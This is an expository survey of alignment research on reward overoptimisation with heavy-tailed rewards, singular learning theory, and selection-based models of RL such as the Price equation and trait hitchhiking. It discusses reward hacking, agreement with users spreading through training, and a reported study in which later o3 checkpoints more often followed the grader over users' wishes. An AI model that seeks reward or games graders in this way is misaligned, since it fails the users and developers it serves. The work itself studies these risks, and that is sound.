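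Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that chance is 1/t³, and a policy raises it to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward for any large t. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats when t is 1,000 and 0.0003 nats when t is a million, and it approaches zero as t grows. With a light tail, such as a chance of e^(−t), the same change requires a KL divergence close to 10 nats for any large t.

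The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A training run that samples a million answers from the original model has about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the nonsense string. The danger is greater if similar strings also get somewhat high rewards, because training can then approach the nonsense string in steps.

Best-of-n with n = 16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, about 90 times the divergence in this example. But it can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before, so the string would still turn up only about once in 60 billion answers. A KL divergence is an average over answers, so it doesn't show how much more likely one particular answer has become.

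Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. One of their examples shows that independence is essential. In it, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other answers perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors.

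### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, including the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the other model's scores also roughly followed a bell curve, but Starling's were ambiguous. Samples of this size reveal little about one-in-a-trillion events, so the researchers also searched directly for text that Starling scored highly. The best text they found scored 1.9 points above the average but was extraordinarily unlikely. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add only 0.019 points to the average reward. (The paper prints 0.026, but its figures imply 0.019.) If scores followed a bell curve, the same divergence could raise the average by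 five standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward models were consistent with light tails, though no search can cover every possible text. If so, heavy tails probably didn't cause the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, as in the example with middling answers. They also argue that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

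Newer work by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, partly agrees, reporting that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large changes in probability, it mostly rose and levelled off. This is because Rényi divergence can be large even when KL is small. For the nonsense-string policy, KL is 0.02 nats, while the commonly used Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the sum of π²/π₀, is 13.8 nats.

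The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tails. Raising a score of 3 to the 8th power gives 6,561, and β stayed at 1, so the penalty also became much weaker relative to the reward. The Rényi divergences in the experiment are also never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better measure.

Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so it would have had no effect on best-of-n. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this by tracking true quality against the rank of the score instead of its size.

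Papers also define "heavy-tailed" differently, so readers should check the definition before applying one paper's findings to another's setting. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) recommends best-of-n for prompts with light tails and more cautious selection for heavy-tailed ones. But its scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. It calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. In its model, the share of answers within 0.01 of the maximum might be 10 percent for a heavy tail and 0.01 percent for a light one.

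The tails of a reward model's scores can also depend on which answers it scores. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a reward model whose scores they had not altered. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate evaluator's score rose and then fell. Light tails on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence of light tails on the answers a policy finds when it optimises against the reward.

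## Check the conditions of the derivation: free energy and selection in models of training

The theorem about light-tailed rewards is correct, but a developer can rely on it only if the tails stay light while the model trains. Two theories of training need the same kind of check. Singular learning theory describes training as Bayesian inference, and a newer group of models describes it as natural selection. Hardly anyone disputes the central equations of either, but people disagree about whether real training runs meet the conditions those equations require.

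### Free energy and the learning coefficient

AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with one of the field's leading researchers, introduces singular learning theory as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for "singular" models, in which some changes to the parameters leave the model's function unchanged. Neural networks are singular, which violates an assumption behind the older formulas of statistics.

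Suppose a Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and then updates on n examples. Take a region of settings around one solution with loss L, the average surprise per example. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of the belief that ends up there, apart from a constant that all regions share. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

and the learner puts most of its belief where F is lowest. The number λ is the learning coefficient. To define it, let V(ε) be the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the region's best. As ε gets small, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a slowly varying factor. With n examples, the learner can tell two settings apart only if their losses differ by about 1/n or more, so the region holds belief of roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of that is Watanabe's formula.

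If the loss rises like a bowl in all d directions, λ is d/2, and the formula becomes a standard one that statisticians use to choose between models. If many changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged, λ is lower. A solution with λ = 10 gets the same penalty as an ordinary model with 20 parameters, even if the network has millions. *My impression of singular learning theory* compares parameter settings to the microstates of a gas, and the comparison is good here because λ ln n is minus the logarithm of a volume of settings.

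Now suppose a network has two solutions, a simple one with a loss of 0.12 and λ = 10, and a complex one with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. After 10,000 examples their free energies are 1,292 and 1,461 nats, so the learner strongly prefers the simple one. After 30,000 they are 3,703 and 3,515, and it prefers the complex one. The two are equal when

0.02n = 40 ln n

which gives n ≈ 19,800. Near that point each further example shifts the log odds by only 0.018 nats, but that is enough to take the learner from 90 percent belief in the simple solution to 90 percent in the complex one within about 240 examples. Researchers call this a phase change. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than ln n, so the exact location is uncertain. An omitted constant of 10 nats would move it by about 560 examples.

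Alignment researchers care about phase changes of this kind because a new behaviour, such as deceiving a user, might form in one. If so, developers could use a theory that locates the change to decide when to look for the behaviour. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues for such work on the historical grounds that steam engines were dangerous until engineers had a science of them. This is a reason to want a theory of training, but it doesn't support singular learning theory in particular.

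### What the experiments measured

To estimate λ for a trained network, researchers let its parameters jitter at random, while restraining them to stay nearby, and measure how far the loss rises on average. Multiplying this rise by n/ln n, where n is the number of training examples, gives the "local learning coefficient". With a million examples and an average rise of 0.001 nats, the coefficient is about 72. The method has an exact counterpart in physics, where a particle jittering in a bowl has an average energy of ½kT per direction, so dividing its average energy by ½kT gives the number of directions. Edmund Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true λ is known.

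Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of phase changes, using a toy model of superposition, a small network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. Their networks had two dimensions and, in the main case, six features to store. The good solutions are polygons with one corner per stored feature, and their losses can be calculated exactly. As the number of examples grew, the Bayesian posterior moved from simple polygons with a high loss to more complex ones with a lower loss. Ordinary training passed through the same family of polygons, with the loss staying flat for long periods and then dropping suddenly.

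In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a language model with about 3 million parameters. Its turning points divided training into five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later built the circuit that lets it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The coefficient rose in most stages but fell in one. Tracking it is useful for finding stages without knowing what to look for. The study doesn't test the formula for n, because nobody had listed the competing solutions, with their losses and coefficients, before training.

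So far, the evidence from larger models is about the coefficient, not phase changes. Einar Urdshals and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, an open family of language models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that the coefficient closely tracked how far a model could be compressed, for instance by rounding its weights. This makes sense because parameters that hardly affect the loss need little precision.

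*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents, with regret (how far an agent falls short of the best policy) in place of loss. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld, a small game played on a grid of squares, regret fell in sharp steps while the coefficient rose in steps. The theory does predict this direction, but the prediction is modest because most accounts of learning would also have the agent start with something simple.

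### A posterior is not a training run

Watanabe's theorem is about a posterior, a distribution over all parameter settings. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, follows a single path from a random start. The difference matters most at a phase change. A posterior moves to the complex solution as soon as that solution has the lower free energy. A network in training is more like the marble in catastrophe theory, which stays in its valley until the valley disappears. If a high ridge separates the two solutions, the network may move long after example 19,800, or never. The number of training steps is also distinct from the number of examples, since a developer can run a million steps on the same 10,000 examples.

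Two sets of experiments compare the distributions directly. Chris Mingard and colleagues, whose results were discussed earlier with the counting arguments, found a fairly close match. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used hundreds of specialised processors to sample posteriors far more accurately than is usual. The sampled networks did better than ordinarily trained ones on normal test data but surprisingly badly on corrupted images. So a posterior can resemble a training run on familiar inputs and still differ on unfamiliar ones. Alignment depends heavily on how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, because developers can already test it on familiar ones.

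Another condition is that n goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theorem is exact in that limit but objects that at finite n the errors can be very large for high-dimensional networks, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. It also objects that the theorem requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. In a model with one parameter w, for example, λ is ¼ if the loss is w⁴ but ½ if the loss is w⁴ + 0.001w², because the second term dominates close enough to zero. Until n is around a million, though, that term has little effect and the learner behaves as if λ were ¼. An estimate of λ from a real network is likewise a measurement at one scale. The theorem is about the value in the limit, although the estimate may well be more useful.

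### Skalse's polynomial

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is the product of two others, and so on up to x⁴, whose coefficient is the product of five. The learner is singular and meets the theory's conditions, but nobody would expect it to generalise as a neural network does.

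A commenter replied that many parameter settings encode the zero polynomial and many encode other polynomials, and wasn't sure which had the lower learning coefficient, λ. Each of the five polynomial coefficients adds ½ to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 2.5 for every polynomial the learner can express. Only the smaller terms can favour one polynomial over another that fits equally well. One such term, proportional to ln ln n, favours the zero polynomial over a polynomial with no zero coefficients by about 22 nats at n = 10,000.

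This supports Skalse. The theory applies to the learner, but which functions the learner favours depends on how its parameters are combined, and one has to work that out separately. Whether those functions suit the task also depends on the task.

Defenders concede much of this. One of them wrote in the discussion that nobody yet understands what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general, but argued that the theory still reduces the problem. For a Bayesian learner that can represent the truth, the expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/n after n training examples, or 0.0025 nats for λ = 50 and n = 20,000. The remaining problem is to explain why λ is low for the solutions that networks find. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggests listing what people want from the theory beside what it currently provides, which would make the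 gap less surprising. Both replies are reasonable, but the λ/n result assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so even a complete explanation of λ would not tell us how a model behaves on data from a different source.

### Training as selection

Models based on selection track how common a trait is in a population, such as the answers a model might give, and don't need a posterior. In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework of this sort, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait of a model more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its purpose is to let people who now argue about such changes in words compare measurements.

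Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer a similar question with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology. Their derivation goes like this:

1. Give each answer a trait score s, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if not. The trait level T is the average score.
2. After a training step, let ω be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1.
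3. The new trait level is then the old average of ω times the new score.
4. Subtracting the old level leaves

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance term is called selection. The other term, transmission, is the change in the scores themselves. An update doesn't change whether a given answer agrees with the user, so for traits like this Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. The covariance formula for policy entropy in reinforcement learning has a similar form, because both formulas describe how an average changes when probabilities shift.

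Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and 60 percent of those are correct, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The reward depends only on correctness, and one update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and of every incorrect answer by ⅔. Agreement still rises from 50 to 58.3 percent. This increase of 0.083 exactly equals the covariance between agreement and the multiplier.

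Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Their best example is the silver foxes of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev. He bred them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Their other example, the long-tailed widowbird, is less convincing. They write that the tail doesn't itself cause the male to have more descendants, but in the experiment they cite, males with tails lengthened by glued-on feathers had more mating success.

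### What the Price equation can and cannot show

The Price equation is an identity, so it fits every training run. If someone added random noise to a network's weights and used no reward, the share of answers that agree with the user would probably change, and the whole change would count as "selection" in the equation. The term covers reward, chance and spillover from one question to another, because all three act through ω. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls the equation an accounting correspondence and not an independent law. The title of *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) calls the result universal, which is true of any identity because an identity is compatible with every outcome.

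The equation also can't predict anything by itself. Calculating the covariance at the next step requires knowing how the covariance changes, which depends on further quantities that the equation doesn't specify. The biologist Richard Lewontin seems to have been the first to notice this, according to *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*. Soubki and colleagues likewise present the equation as a way to account for changes, not to predict them.

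This affects how to read their experiments. In one, they trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. The questions could come with a hint from the user. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or there were no hints in training, the effect was near zero. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

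That agreement shows that one can estimate the covariance well from samples, but it couldn't have shown that the Price equation was wrong. The finding about hints is informative, but it isn't obviously a case of hitchhiking. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as likely to be right as a random guess, so following it earns reward directly, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. A covariance can't distinguish a trait that earns reward from one that merely accompanies it. Soubki and colleagues do show hitchhiking clearly in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where a trait had no influence on reward but was correlated with a hidden quality that did. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

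In their other experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of the internal activity of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on mathematics problems. The estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. Features correlated with reward at the start generally moved in the expected direction, then levelled off after three to five steps while accuracy kept improving. To keep the transmission term at zero, they froze the network up to the layer they measured, which they say may be impractical in real training runs.

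### Adding a rule for the update

To get a forecast, one has to add an assumption about how reward changes probabilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for GRPO, using ideas from population genetics. A behaviour that appears in a fraction π of answers, with an average advantage Ā over the typical answer, gains log-weight of κηπĀ per batch, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Let g be the gap in advantage between answers with the behaviour and answers without it. Then Ā is g(1 − π) for answers with the behaviour and −gπ for the rest, and the log odds L of the behaviour change at the rate

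dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π)

By contrast, the log odds of a gene with a constant advantage s rise by s per generation however rare it is. The gene takes 4.6/s generations to go from 1 percent of a population to half, and 6.9/s to get there from 0.1 percent. If c stands for 2κηg and stays constant, the behaviour takes 108/c batches to reach half from 1 percent and 1,013/c from 0.1 percent. Starting ten times rarer therefore makes the behaviour take more than nine times as long, but the gene only 1.5 times as long. Applying the gene formula to this training rule would greatly overestimate how quickly rare bad behaviours spread. Some other training rules do follow the gene formula, so one has to check which rule a developer uses.

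The formula's predictions can be wrong, and the Beam report compared them with 318 training runs. The report found that a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together predicted the outcome better than prevalence alone. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the same dependence on the starting point "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

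### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as reasoning about what would get a high reward and acting on the answer. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model that considers faking its test results, and decides against it only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

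An example using the update rule in the Beam report illustrates the prediction. Suppose training is split evenly over K environments. In each one, a local habit that works only there starts in 10 percent of answers, and a general strategy starts in 0.1 percent. Both have the same advantage. Only one batch in K trains a given local habit, while every batch trains the general strategy, so their early gains per batch are proportional to 0.1/K and 0.001. The local habit gains ten times as fast with 10 environments, but the general strategy gains faster with more than 100. If the general strategy starts ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments to gain faster than the local habit.

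That boundary is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of reward-seeking, also found a roughly straight boundary.

The calculation assumes that practice in one environment transfers fully to the others, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out. If only a tenth of each gain transfers, the boundary moves from 100 environments to about 1,000. Another comment points out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably transfers well too. The same is probably true of honestly trying to do what the user asked. The mathematics therefore gives a reason to expect general strategies, but showing which one a model will learn takes separate evidence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do well under selection, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It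 notes that some training techniques can make aligned motivations almost as successful.

Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the decomposition on several reinforcement learning pipelines, which shows that it can account for changes in trait rates. The claim about variety needs a separate test, in which developers hold compute fixed, change only the number of environments, and measure reward-seeking at the end.

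The existing evidence on reward-seeking comes from less controlled comparisons. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow. That explanation fits the framework, but would support it only if someone had calculated beforehand how much training was needed and how varied it had to be.

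### Looser appeals to evolution

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes selection without a formula for the update. A pattern of thought becomes more common if the behaviour it leads to causes that pattern to be selected, and patterns that were likely before training have an initial advantage. This is a sensible way to organise hypotheses, but it can't be used to calculate a number like the 100 environments above.

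It also moves from actions to motivations, which adds a condition, because different motivations can earn the same reward. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) restates a framework in which rewarding a behaviour also reinforces the motivation behind it, to the extent that the behaviour came from that motivation, and the effect spreads to similar tasks. Someone applying this to a real model has to find out which motivation produced the behaviour and which tasks the model treats as similar.

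The most common argument from evolution in alignment is that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so an AI trained for a goal may also end up wanting something else. Quintin Pope and others object that evolution could adjust only the genome, so most of what a brain learns comes from a person's lifetime, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly. This objection concerns how the terms of the analogy match up, since it isn't clear whether the weights correspond to the genes or to the brain. Human evolution does show that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from the selection criterion. But it is a single case from a very different process, so it is little evidence of how often training will do the same.

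*Fruit of Preterition* uses natural selection to study agency. It gives a mathematical account of how "individuals" form from coalitions of smaller replicators, but explicitly leaves the link to neural networks for later posts.

Biologists have recently had more success borrowing in the other direction. In 1961 Motoo Kimura derived a relation between the information a population gains through selection and the fitness it loses while adapting. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (2026), McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues found that Kimura's model doesn't fit selection experiments with *E. coli*. They replaced the model's measure of inefficiency with regret, a concept from machine learning theory, and proved limits on the information gained that hold even when the environment changes arbitrarily. They then checked those limits in experiments.
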